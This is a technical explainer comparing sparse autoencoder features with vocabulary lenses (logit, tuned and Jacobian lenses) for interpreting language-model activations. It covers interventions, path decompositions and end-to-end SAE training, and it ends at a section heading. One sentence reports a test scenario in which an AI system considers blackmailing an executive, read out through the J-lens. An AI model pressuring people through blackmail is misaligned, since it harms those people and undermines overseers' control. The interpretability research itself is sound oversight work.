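# Do sparse autoencoder features capture causal structure that vocabulary lenses miss?

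## Sparse autoencoders, vocabulary lenses and interventions

Sparse autoencoders and vocabulary lenses are two methods for interpreting a language model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes while processing text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and researchers then have to work out what each entry represents. A vocabulary lens converts the same activation into a score for every word or word fragment the model can output, so its results are already labelled. However, the model may also use information that doesn't correspond to any word, which a lens can't label. SAE entries don't have to correspond to words, so some of them might represent this information. To test whether any of these entries affect the model's behaviour, researchers have to change the activations and observe what the model does.

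To complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider, although the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found "spider" in the middle layers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they swapped the internal directions for "spider" and "ant", the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

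### The residual stream and the unembedding

Current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream starts as an embedding of the token. Each layer reads from it through a linear projection and adds its output back to it. Attention layers move information between positions, while MLP layers work within a single position. The residual stream at layer $\ell$, written $h_\ell$, is therefore the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

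After the last layer, the model rescales the vector in a normalisation step and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Because layers only add to the stream, a vector written in the middle of the model stays there until the end unless a later layer cancels it. Its direct effect on the output comes through the unembedding $W_U$ alone, which reads the vector and raises some logits. Its indirect effect comes through later layers, which read the vector and write something else. In the spider prompt, the correct answer depends on the indirect effect. The direct effect of a "spider" direction would be to promote the wrong answer, "spider", so later layers have to read the direction and retrieve the number of legs.

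Elhage and colleagues point out that a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 times as many neurons as dimensions have therefore been able to write to the stream. They add that the stream has no privileged basis, so rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. There is thus no particular reason to expect a single coordinate of $h_\ell$ to be meaningful. Many researchers suppose instead that a model stores information along a very large number of overlapping directions, only a few of which are active at once. This is the superposition hypothesis, and SAEs are an attempt to recover those directions.

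### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE is a small network that researchers train separately, on activations collected from one location in a finished language model. It has two halves. The encoder decides how strongly each of $m$ features is active, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active ones:

$$f(h)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(h)\,d_i .$$

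ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so a feature is either off or positively active. The vector $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, which is what the feature contributes to the rebuilt activation $\hat h$. The number of features $m$ is the dictionary size, and it is usually many times the dimension of the residual stream. One of the SAEs that Gurnee and colleagues used, at a layer halfway through the model, has a million features.

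Training minimises a sum of two terms,

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(h)\Big],$$

with each $d_i$ held at unit length. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The second penalises activity, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the price. Without the length constraint the network could dodge the penalty by shrinking its activations and stretching its decoder directions to compensate. Some SAEs drop the penalty and simply keep the $k$ largest feature activations at each position.

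Two numbers describe the result. L0 is the average number of features active at one token position; a lower L0 usually makes for features that are easier to interpret and a worse reconstruction. The reconstruction error is what remains, $\varepsilon=h-\hat h$. Any activation is then exactly the sum of a constant, the active features and the error:

$$h=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_i f_i(h)\,d_i+\varepsilon .$$

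The error term $\varepsilon$ may contain information that the model uses, so replacing $h$ with $\hat h$ in an experiment could delete that information along with whatever the experimenter meant to change. The cleaner procedure changes one feature's contribution and leaves $\varepsilon$ unchanged.

The standard SAE training objective does not include the language model's behaviour. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that squared error rewards directions for how much they vary, whereas a behavioural test measures what happens when they change. The review describes one site in a network where, at token positions after the first, replacing the values of the highest-variance direction with values from other inputs had no effect. An SAE trained on that site still used 593 features for this direction, while an end-to-end variant, whose training also takes the model's output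 into account, used two.

Good reconstruction does not guarantee useful features for intervention either. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) compared 15 dictionaries for a model of telescope data. The dictionary that worked best for steering was worse than average at reconstructing the model's activations, and only about a tenth of its features ever became active. Although this was not a language model, dictionaries for language models are also trained to reconstruct activations, not to produce features useful for intervention.

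### Three vocabulary lenses

A vocabulary lens applies a fixed map to an intermediate activation and passes the result to the model's unembedding. The three commonly used lenses differ only in this map. Their scores, without the final normalisation, are as follows.

| Lens | Scores over the vocabulary | Where the map comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | $W_U\,h_\ell$ | No map: the activation goes straight to the unembedding |
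| Tuned lens | $W_U\,(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)$ | Training to match the model's final output |
| Jacobian lens (J-lens) | $W_U\,J_\ell\,h_\ell$ | The average effect of layer $\ell$ on the final layer |

The logit lens computes what the model would output if every layer after $\ell$ added nothing. It assumes that intermediate layers already use the same coordinates as the output. This assumption is reasonable late in the model, where little computation remains, but fails in earlier layers.

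Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, treat each layer as an incremental update to a running prediction of the next token. Their lens corrects for the change of coordinates with a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$ for each layer, while the language model stays frozen. According to the *Tuned Lens* documentation, training minimises the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, from the lens's prediction to the model's final output. This objective favours reporting the final answer early over showing the intermediate steps, an effect Gurnee and colleagues observed on prompts with an unstated intermediate.

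The J-lens gets its map from the model's own sensitivities. Suppose one nudges the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The nudge travels through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer vector at that position and at every later one. For a small nudge the relation is linear, and the matrix that describes it is the Jacobian, $G_{t\to t'}=\partial h_{\text{final},t'}/\partial h_{\ell,t}$. Its entry in row $i$, column $j$ is the rate at which coordinate $i$ of the final vector moves when coordinate $j$ of the intermediate vector does. The J-lens averages this matrix over source positions, over target positions from the source onward, and over prompts:

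$$J_\ell=\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{prompts},\;t,\;t'\ge t}\;G_{t\to t'}.$$

Gurnee and colleagues, who introduced the method, averaged the Jacobian over a thousand text sequences of 128 tokens each. On any one prompt, the Jacobian reflects both the model's general disposition to say a word and the prompt's particular use of the concept. Averaging should largely cancel the particular uses, leaving the words that an activation tends to make the model say, now or later, across many contexts.

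Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is the lens direction $v_w$ in the residual stream for one vocabulary token $w$. The token's score is essentially the inner product $\langle v_w,h_\ell\rangle$. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes out the normalisation omitted above, which multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and divides all scores by a common scale. One can fold the gain into the lens directions, and the common scale doesn't change the ranking of the scores.

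The J-lens is causal in construction and the tuned lens is statistical, but the two kinds of map are closely related. Let $y$ be the average of the final-layer vectors at the current and later positions. The least-squares linear prediction of $y$ from $h_\ell$ has slope $\mathrm{Cov}(y,h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show that the average Jacobian equals this slope when the activations follow a Gaussian distribution. Real activations are not Gaussian, which introduces one error, and a second comes from curvature that no linear map can reproduce. In Qwen3-8B, both errors were smaller in layers closer to the output. Yan and colleagues attribute the J-lens's failure in early layers to these errors. Gurnee and colleagues, who also found mostly noise in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, leave open whether the lens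 fails there or the early layers hold nothing that the model could put into words.

The Hugging Face community article *J-Space* (2026) compares two vocabulary lenses in a small experiment on Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer open model from Google, using the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, the middle layers give generic continuations such as "been" and "not"; "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, before "legs" and "claws" replace it at the top.

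### The J-space

A vocabulary lens has one direction per token, and there are more tokens than residual stream dimensions, so the lens directions may span the whole stream. If they do, every activation is a weighted sum of lens directions in infinitely many ways, so saying that an activation is "made of" them doesn't distinguish it from any other.

Gurnee and colleagues get a meaningful object by limiting the sums. They define the J-space as the set of points

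$$\sum_{w\in S} a_w v_w,\qquad a_w\ge 0,\quad |S|\le k,$$

in which only a few directions take part and none has a negative weight. They usually set $k$ at 25 or below. The number comes from adding lens directions one at a time until the next one improves the reconstruction of an activation by less than a random direction would; in the middle layers the median count levels off at about 25.

Despite its name, the J-space is a union of cones, not a linear subspace. Each cone contains the combinations of up to $k$ lens directions with nonnegative weights. A linear subspace contains the sum of any two of its points and the negative of each, but the J-space generally doesn't. If $k = 25$, adding a point built from 25 directions to a point built from 25 others gives a sum that may need all 50, and reversing the sign of a point makes its weights negative. For a simpler example, take three lens directions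 that span a plane and set $k = 1$. The J-space is then three rays from the origin, and the midpoint between two points on different rays generally lies on none of them.

The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in this set. A step-by-step search called gradient pursuit finds it approximately. The rest is the non-J-space component, which contains most of the variance. At the median count of active directions, the J-space explained at most 10% of activation variance beyond what the same number of random directions explained. Because a component's variance does not determine its influence, this figure alone does not show how much of the model's behaviour depends on either part.

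### Interventions

In an intervention, researchers edit the residual stream at chosen layers and positions, let the model continue running, and compare its output with that of an unmodified run. The edit can target an SAE feature or a lens direction.

Ablating an SAE feature means setting its activation to zero, which subtracts $f_i(h)\,d_i$ from the stream. Ablating a lens direction usually means projecting it out, so that $h$ becomes $h-\langle h,u\rangle u$, where $u$ is the direction scaled to unit length. The two operations differ even when $d_i$ and $u$ are the same, because projection also removes what other features contribute along that direction. A comparison between features and lens directions has to use the same operation for both, or it will partly measure the difference between the operations.

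Steering adds a multiple of a direction, $h\leftarrow h+\alpha d$. This can show that the direction can produce a behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the model ordinarily uses the direction for that purpose, because a large enough $\alpha$ can push activations far outside their normal range.

A swap combines removal and addition. Put the lens directions for "spider" and "ant" side by side in a matrix $V=[v_{\text{spider}}\;v_{\text{ant}}]$ and compute the activation's coordinates on them, $c=V^{\dagger}h$. The symbol $V^{\dagger}$ stands for the pseudoinverse. Plain inner products would not do here, because the two directions overlap and each inner product would count part of the other concept. The swap then exchanges the two coordinates:

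$$h_{\text{patched}}=h+V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big),$$

where $\sigma$ reverses the order of the two entries. If the coordinates were, say, 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", the edit would subtract four units of $v_{\text{spider}}$ and add four units of $v_{\text{ant}}$. Everything in the activation at right angles to both directions stays as it was. For the web-spinning prompt Gurnee and colleagues applied the swap at all token positions, and "6" replaced "8" at the top of the output.

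The swap might instead have exchanged the answers directly, if the "spider" direction contained a little of "8" and the "ant" direction a little of "6". Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping either the intermediate concept or the answer over different ranges of layers. If the concept swap worked only because the concept directions contained the answers, both swaps should have worked at the same depth. The concept swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which fits a model that first represents the spider and then retrieves the number of legs.

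Clamping tests whether an edit's effect passes through particular coordinates. The experimenter edits one part of the activation and, for the rest of the run, holds the chosen coordinates at their values from the unmodified run, which removes any effect that depends on changes to them. For 90 prompts like the spider example, Gurnee and colleagues built a second representation of the hidden concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the concept. They then swapped only the part of this representation outside the J-space. This flipped the answer on 28% of prompts, but on only 6% when the concept's J-space coordinates were clamped. Most of the effect had therefore passed through the J-space. Later layers had evidently used the edited component to represent the concept in a form the lens can detect.

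### Measures of effect

The simplest measure is the change in one token's logit or log-probability. It is sensitive and shows the direction of the change, but the experimenter has to choose the token beforehand. If ablating a feature in the spider prompt moved the model from "8" to "many", the change in the logit of "6" would reveal little.

KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary. With $P$ as the model's output distribution before the edit and $Q$ as the distribution after it,

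$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{w}P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)} .$$

The score is zero when nothing has changed and grows as the distributions become more different. It doesn't show what kind of change occurred, so an edit that turns "8" into "6" can score about the same as one that turns the output into nonsense.

The flip rate is the share of trials in which the edit makes a predicted answer the model's top output. It is the most demanding of these measures because the experimenter must specify the new answer in advance. On 50 prompts with a hidden intermediate step, J-lens swaps flipped the answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The flip rate can hide partial effects. In another set of 192 swaps, covering countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 succeeded at normal strength and 101 at double strength. In many of the failures, the model kept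 its original answer while the predicted one appeared lower in the ranked outputs. A low flip rate may mean that a direction is irrelevant, or only that the edit was too weak to displace an answer the model was confident in.

### When a feature captures what a lens misses

A vocabulary lens can be applied to an SAE feature as well as to an activation. Multiplying the feature's decoder direction by the lens map and the unembedding, $W_U J_\ell d_i$, gives a score for each token, and the top-scoring tokens sometimes make the feature's meaning clear. Gurnee and colleagues describe a feature for numerical constraints and ranges whose top tokens are "limits", "Limit" and the same word in other languages. But the top tokens for another feature, which tracks the loop variable in a countdown loop in computer code, have nothing to do with loops. Gurnee and colleagues measure this difference with lens-kurtosis,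 the excess kurtosis of the token scores, which is high when a few tokens score far above the rest. It is 20.9 for the first feature and 0.3 for the second.

The loop feature is interpretable, and the lens does not provide a name for it. But its label comes from the texts on which it activates, which does not show that it has a causal role. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) states that evidence about when a feature activates does not establish that it contributes to the output, and that a causal claim requires an intervention. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) makes the same point about the scores researchers use to select features for a behaviour. A feature more strongly associated with the behaviour does not necessarily have a larger effect when removed. Even a decoder direction that exactly matches a true feature is not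 sufficient evidence. In the toy model of *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), where the true features are known, the encoder can fail to activate the matching direction when the true feature is present.

A feature captures what a lens misses if changing it changes the model's behaviour in a way that the lens reading neither names nor predicts. Failing to predict the change is not enough. Taken literally, the lens scores of the "spider" direction predict that the model will become more likely to say "spider", not "8". But the lens has not missed the spider, because it names the concept and a reader who knows how many legs a spider has can work out the rest. Failing to name a concept is not enough either. A feature might have no nameable concept among its top tokens while its lens scores still predict how the logits will move, in which case the lens has captured the feature's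 effect, though less legibly. A feature therefore meets the definition if it has a reproducible effect on behaviour, its top tokens are unrelated to that effect, and $W_U J_\ell d_i$ does not predict the change in the output. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* allows for features of this sort, which contribute coherently to the output without pushing it along any single shared direction in the logits.

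The definition also depends on which layers the lens reads. Suppose an SAE has a web-spinning feature that looks like noise through the J-lens at its own layer, and ablating it makes the model lose the answer "8". If clamping the "spider" coordinate in later layers restores the answer, the feature causes something the lens shows a few layers later. Reading only the feature's layer would miss it, while reading all layers would miss only an early step. If the answer stays lost under the clamp, the feature acts through a route outside the "spider" direction. Clamping the rest of the J-space as well would then show whether any lens direction carries the effect.

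## What a vocabulary lens leaves out, in theory

A lens replaces all the later layers of a model with one fixed matrix. A feature meets the definition above only if its effect on the output depends on something this replacement discards. Following a small edit through the later layers shows what each lens discards.

### The paths from an edit to the output

Suppose one adds a small multiple $\varepsilon$ of a direction $d$ to the residual stream at layer $\ell$. Each later attention or MLP block reads the stream and adds its own output, so block $k$ turns $h$ into $h+R_k(h)$. A small change $\delta$ in the block's input therefore leaves the block as $\delta+B_k\delta$, where $B_k$ is the Jacobian of $R_k$. The original change survives, and the block adds its response to it. With $n$ blocks left before the output, and the final normalisation again omitted, the logits change by

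$$\Delta\approx\varepsilon\,W_U\,(I+B_n)\cdots(I+B_1)\,d=\varepsilon\,W_U\Big[d+\sum_k B_k d+\sum_{j<k}B_kB_j\,d+\dots\Big].$$

Each term in the brackets is a path from the edit to the output. The first, $W_U d$, is the direct effect. In $B_k d$, one block responds to the direction. In $B_kB_j d$, block $k$ responds to the output of block $j$, as when one layer turns "spins webs" into "spider" and a later one turns "spider" into "8". Since a path can pass through each block or skip it, $n$ blocks give $2^n$ paths. GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model that researchers still use for such work, has 12 blocks after its sixth layer and so 4,096 paths.

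The logit lens keeps only the direct term. The J-lens computes the whole product on many texts and averages the results.

The same formula covers several token positions if $h$ stands for the vectors at all positions together. The direct path stays at its own position, so an edit can reach later positions only through attention. Effects on later positions seem to account for much of the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic invited, points out that versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position outperformed the logit lens only mildly in the quantitative tests.

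### A worked example

Consider a residual stream with three axes and a token A whose logit reads axis 1. One later layer writes to axis 1. It adds twice the value on axis 3, and it adds three times the value on axis 2 in half of all contexts and subtracts the same amount in the other half. The logit of A is then

$$h_1+2h_3+3s\,h_2,\qquad s=\pm1 .$$

| Unit direction | Logit lens | J-lens | True effect on A |
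|---|---|---|---|
| Axis 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Axis 2 | 0 | 0 | +3 or −3 |
| Axis 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The logit lens misses axis 3 because that axis's effect is indirect. The J-lens recovers it, but both lenses give zero for axis 2, which has the largest effect of the three in every context.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) contains a similar construction. One direction has the same effect in all contexts, while the effect of a second changes sign at random between contexts and alternates from one later position to the next. Averaging removes the second direction, so every nonzero lens direction points along the first, even though the second can contain nearly all of the variance in the activations.

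In a language model, a direction that represents "this statement is true" could show such a reversal. It should make "yes" more likely after the question "Is this correct?" and less likely after "Is this wrong?". If the two questions were equally common, the average effect on "yes" would be zero. The lens might still identify the direction through the word "true", which the model could say in many other contexts. A direction disappears from the J-lens entirely only if its effects cancel for every token.

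The average also depends on the choice of texts. If the sign in the example were positive in three quarters of contexts, the J-lens would give a value of 1.5 for axis 2, which is wrong in every context. *Sparse Readout Prism* describes a real case in which lenses fitted on English text and lenses fitted on Chinese text indicate different languages for the same hidden state.

Effects can cancel in interventions too. An experimenter who ablated axis 2 and averaged the signed change in A's logit would also get zero. Averaging absolute changes or KL divergences would avoid this, since neither can be negative. *JLD* (2026), a method for measuring how similar two images look, avoids cancellation in a lens by squaring a vision encoder's responses before averaging them. In the example, the average squared effects are 1, 9 and 4, so axis 2 ranks first. But squaring discards the sign, so the result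 would show that axis 2 affects A, not whether it makes A more or less likely.

One could also replace the average with each context's exact Jacobian, which would correctly give +3 or −3 for axis 2. However, an exact Jacobian also reflects everything else particular to the context. *How to track your tangent space* (2026), which tried exact Jacobians on Qwen, OLMo and LLaMA models, suggests that this contextual information adds noise and probably makes the readings worse.

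### Attention patterns

An attention head outputs a weighted average $o=\sum_j a_j u_j$ of vectors $u_j$ that it reads from the current and earlier positions. An edit can change what the head reads, $u_j$, or how much weight it gives to each position, $a_j$. The weights come from a softmax over match scores. If an edit raises the score of position $j$ by a small amount $\delta$, the output changes by

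$$\delta\,a_j\,(u_j-o).$$

The change depends on what is at position $j$. Suppose a direction marks a word as the subject of the sentence, and a later head uses the mark to find that word. Strengthening the mark would promote "Paris" in a text about Paris and "Rome" in a text about Rome. If we averaged the effect over many texts, every token would be promoted a little and none would stand out. The effects cancel as they did in the worked example, but over the whole vocabulary.

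The logit lens ignores later attention. The standard J-lens includes changes in the attention pattern, but averaging may remove most of their effect. Gurnee and colleagues also tested a version that holds the patterns fixed while computing the Jacobian, so that only changes in $u_j$ count. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, this could make the lens directions more causally effective under ablation. The averaged pattern effects may therefore add more noise than signal to the lens. Pattern changes could still matter to the model, which uses them one context at a time.

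### Edits of realistic size

Both lenses assume that an edit twice as large has twice the effect. Ablations and swaps are often large enough to break this assumption.

For example, a later neuron might compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1.5)$, where features $x$ and $y$ each have activation 0 or 1, so that it responds only when both are active. When only $y$ is active, a small increase in $x$ does nothing, so the Jacobian with respect to $x$ is zero, yet turning $x$ fully on would raise the output from 0 to 0.5. When both are active, the Jacobian with respect to $x$ is 1, which predicts that removing $x$ would lower the output by 1, but the actual drop is 0.5. No choice of averaging weights makes a linear map correct in all these cases. Yan and colleagues' curvature error measures the same problem in a real model, Qwen3-8B.

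However, restricting the lens to small edits has an advantage. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* argues that an infinitesimal change to an activation is too weak to trigger further processing. The J-lens therefore shows what the activation contains now, whereas a method that fits the final output can pick up what the model will later compute from it. That would explain why the tuned lens tends to skip from the question to the answer. A lens that predicted large edits better might be worse at showing intermediate steps.

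*iLens* (2026) abandons the fixed linear map. It runs the transformer's own operations on an isolated representation and so keeps their nonlinearity.

### Concepts without a token

The three losses above concern the map from the activation to the output. The vocabulary imposes a separate limit, because a lens has one direction per token and many concepts take several tokens to write. In a test scenario where an AI system considers blackmailing an executive, the J-lens showed "black", the first fragment of "blackmail". For a question that depended on photosynthesis, it showed "phot". *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* gives the example of the number twenty-two in a model that splits numbers into digits. Such a model probably has a direction for twenty-two but no token for it.

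Gurnee and colleagues built a template lens to get around this. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that end just before the word would appear. They averaged the model's activations at the end of these passages, subtracted the average for other words, and corrected for correlations between coordinates. The resulting direction distinguishes contexts where the model is about to output the word from those where it isn't.

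When asked the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer, the model answered "Russian". Swapping the template lens's directions for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the answer to "German", but swapping the J-lens directions for the fragments "tch" and "beeth" did not. On 126 questions with hidden concepts of one to four tokens, the J-lens found far fewer of the longer concepts, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. But the template lens is partly a statistical method like the tuned lens, and it too sometimes shows the final answer instead of the hidden concept.

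An SAE feature for blackmail would therefore beat the J-lens, but it would not show a limit of vocabulary lenses in general, because a longer word list would supply the missing label. Cancelled effects are a more serious loss because adding words does not restore them.

### What "missed" can mean

Gurnee and colleagues report that the J-lens directions typically span the whole stream. When they do, the lens gives every nonzero direction a nonzero score for at least one token. A feature's direction therefore almost never lies outside the space that the lens directions span, so this rarely explains why a lens misses a feature. The early layers come closest to an exception, since most of the variation among J-lens directions there lies in a small subspace.

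The span argument rules out one meaning of "missed" but leaves two others. There may be no sparse non-negative combination of lens directions close to a given direction, so no short list of words describes it. Or the lens may wrongly predict how the direction affects the output.

Adding two tokens to the worked example shows that these are different failures. Let token B read axis 2 and token C read axis 3, with nothing else changed. The J-lens directions are now

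$$v_A=(1,0,2),\qquad v_B=(0,1,0),\qquad v_C=(0,0,1),$$

and together they span all three dimensions. Axis 2 is exactly $v_B$, so it belongs to the J-space even with a single active direction. The lens calls it "B" and correctly predicts that it raises B's logit by 1. It still predicts no effect on A, where the true effect is three times as large.

Axis 1 is the opposite case. The lens predicts its effects perfectly (1 on A and 0 on B and C), but the axis lies outside the J-space. The only way to build it from lens directions is $v_A-2v_C$, which has a negative weight, and the nearest J-space point accounts for only 20% of its squared length.

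A feature's J-space share, whether low or high, is therefore not evidence about whether the feature has effects the lens cannot predict. Sparse expressibility measures how well a few words describe a direction. Testing for causal structure requires comparing the predicted change in the logits with the change that an intervention produces in each context, because averages can hide differences between contexts. In the example, the averages would agree perfectly on axis 2.

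### Query Lens

Some SAE features that look meaningless through the logit lens may become interpretable once their indirect effects are included. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Query Lens* using the path decomposition. They treat a feature as a query to the later modules: the feature writes $d$ into the residual stream, and each module $k$ reads it and responds with $B_k d$. Their lens adds the direct effect, these responses and the effects along all longer paths, then applies the unembedding.

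They also trace the feature's encoder direction back to the input embeddings, which gives a list of the tokens that would activate the feature most strongly if they replaced the current input token.

For the output test, Lee and colleagues steered each feature to a fixed strength, measured by KL divergence, on 100 neutral openings such as "Findings show that". They recorded the 25 tokens that rose most in the model's ranking. The output score is the share of these tokens that appears in the lens's top 25. For the input test, they collected at least 20 sentences in which the feature was active and took the most strongly activating token from each. The input score is the share of those tokens that appears in the lens's top 25. The output scores below use the decoder direction, and the input scores use the encoder direction.

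| Model | Output: logit lens | Output: tuned lens | Output: Query Lens | Input: logit lens | Input: Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12.6% | 12.0% | 15.2% | 7.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 6.1% | 5.4% | 10.6% | 0.7% | 21.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7.8% | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.7% | 14.1% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 8.3% | 8.1% | 9.4% | 1.9% | 21.7% |

Query Lens had the best score in every column pair, but its gains were much smaller on the output side. For Gemma-3-1B and Qwen-3-1.7B, the 95% confidence intervals for the logit lens and Query Lens overlap. The tuned lens did no better than the logit lens. Lee and colleagues attribute this to its training on whole activations, which differ in size and structure from a single feature's direction.

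The top tokens also became easier to interpret. GPT-5-nano rated each list from 0 to 10 on how well it fitted a single theme. For decoder directions in Qwen-3-1.7B, the average rose from 5.1 with the logit lens to 7.0 with Query Lens.

The output side of Query Lens uses the same product of Jacobians that the J-lens averages. Some features that were unreadable through the logit lens became readable once the lens included indirect effects, so a feature that the logit lens misses may still be readable through another vocabulary lens. However, even the best output score leaves out about 85% of the tokens that steering promoted most. That figure doesn't measure how much of a feature's effect the lens misses, because a token can miss the cut-off by one rank and the steering was not infinitesimal. But the lens could still predict many effects wrongly.

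In the same experiments, the output score also depended on the size of the edit. One comparison method sets a feature to a chosen activation and records how the logits change. In Gemma-3-270M, the method's output score was 5.9% at an activation of 1 and 9.7% at an activation of 10. A linear effect would have ranked the tokens the same way at both settings.

Lee and colleagues also measured how much a feature's effect varies with context. At each of four layers of Gemma-3-1B, they followed 100 features through the later layers on many inputs and compared the resulting vectors. Variation around the average made up 89% of the vectors' mean squared length at layer 7 and 20% at layer 22, so averaging over contexts keeps about 11% at layer 7 and 80% at layer 22. In the worked example, a unit edit on axis 2 reaches the output unchanged, but with three units on axis 1 added or subtracted, so axis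 2 would score 90%. Axis 3 would score 0%. By this measure, features at layer 7 are much closer to axis 2 than to axis 3.

Including indirect effects nevertheless helped most at layer 7, where it raised the output score from 1.0% with the logit lens to 4.6%. At layer 22 it lowered the score from 18.3% to 15.6%, because little indirect effect was left to capture and the extra paths mostly added noise. A version that kept only the direct term and the paths through one module matched the full product at layer 7 and beat it at layer 22, so much of the usable signal seems to be in short paths.

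The authors also propose that each later layer reads features through its own small subspace, or channel. In GPT-2 Small, whose stream has 768 dimensions, they used linear maps of rank 64 to predict how later layers respond to 1,000 features per layer. The maps explained more than half of the squared size of the responses to features left out of the fitting. Maps into the same layer overlapped much more than maps into different layers. However, this overlap compares the spaces that contain the responses, so it shows that layers write to different subspaces and is weaker evidence about which subspaces they read.

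The large difference between the input and output columns suggests that what activates a feature is often not what it promotes. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, found the same when they used an automated agent to describe features of Gemma models. Among features with reliable descriptions for both input and output, the two meanings were not equivalent in 70.7% of cases. A mismatch between the texts that activate a feature and the lens's top tokens therefore doesn't show that the lens is wrong.

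### Reconstruction is not a causal objective

The losses above make it possible for an SAE to find causal directions that a lens misses. But the standard SAE objective, which ignores the model's behaviour, does nothing to favour such directions. Take a feature that occurs alone, with strength $x$ along its direction. If the SAE gives it activation $a$, the loss is

$$(x-a)^2+\lambda a ,$$

which is smallest at $a=x-\lambda/2$, or at zero if $x$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=0.4$, an SAE would ignore axis 2 of the worked example at a strength of 0.1, although it moves A's logit by 0.3. It would faithfully record a fourth axis with a strength of 10 that no later layer reads.

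In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) argue on these grounds that SAEs may learn more about the structure of the data than about the network's computation. A larger dictionary can keep lowering the loss by splitting features into more specific ones, and in the limit it could give each data point its own entry. The features that matter to the output would compete with these distinctions for space in the dictionary. Braun and colleagues suggest that this may be why earlier experiments found that the reconstruction error had substantial causal effects.

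*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a case where SAE features had no causal advantage over random directions. The SAE had 1,024 features and covered the query and key vectors of one attention head, which determine where the head attends. This head helped connect a "plural noun" feature to a later "say a plural verb" feature. Ablating a single SAE feature weakened the connection by more than half for 11.04% of the features, compared with 11.62% for random directions. The result covers only one head, but it concerns attention patterns, where averaging also causes problems for the J-lens.

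SAEs can still learn causal directions despite this objection. At a strength of 5, axis 2 would be strong enough for the SAE to learn, whether its effect on A was positive, negative or different in every context. Neither the sign changes that hide a direction from the J-lens nor the absence of any effect stops an SAE from learning it, so its dictionary can contain both the directions the lens averages away and directions that do nothing.

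End-to-end training tries to remedy this by putting the model's behaviour into the loss. Braun and colleagues replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, run the remaining layers and compare the output with that of the unmodified model. The language model stays frozen, and the SAE learns to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}}=\mathrm{KL}+\lambda\sum_i f_i(h),$$

where KL is the divergence between the two output distributions. This loss includes indirect effects, attention patterns and the nonlinear response to a full-sized replacement. It also avoids the cancellation that affects the J-lens. Leaving out axis 2 would change the output in both kinds of context, and since neither divergence can be negative, they add up.

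The remedy introduces a new risk. The reconstruction might produce the right output by a route that the original model doesn't use, for example by exploiting a transformation in a later layer that normally serves another purpose. Braun and colleagues therefore tested a second version, which also penalises differences from the original activations in all later layers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}}+\frac{\beta}{L-\ell}\sum_{k>\ell}\lVert \hat h_k-h_k\rVert^2 .$$

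Here $\hat h_k$ is the activation at layer $k$ after the replacement, and $\beta$ weights the penalty. The penalty keeps the computation closer to the original, but it brings back some of the pressure to reconstruct activations that don't affect the output.

Both versions reward the dictionary as a whole, so two features might cancel each other's side effects, making the output right when both are present and wrong when either is missing. Ablating one would then have a large effect, but that effect would be due more to how the two features interact than to anything the original model represents.

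## Evidence from model weights

An SAE can learn directions that a lens misses. Researchers can partly determine from fixed weights how many features in a real dictionary are like this and whether the model uses them. They can pass a feature's decoder direction through a lens to see whether it has a readable meaning, and through the model's weight matrices to see which components respond to it.

### Lens-kurtosis and types of feature

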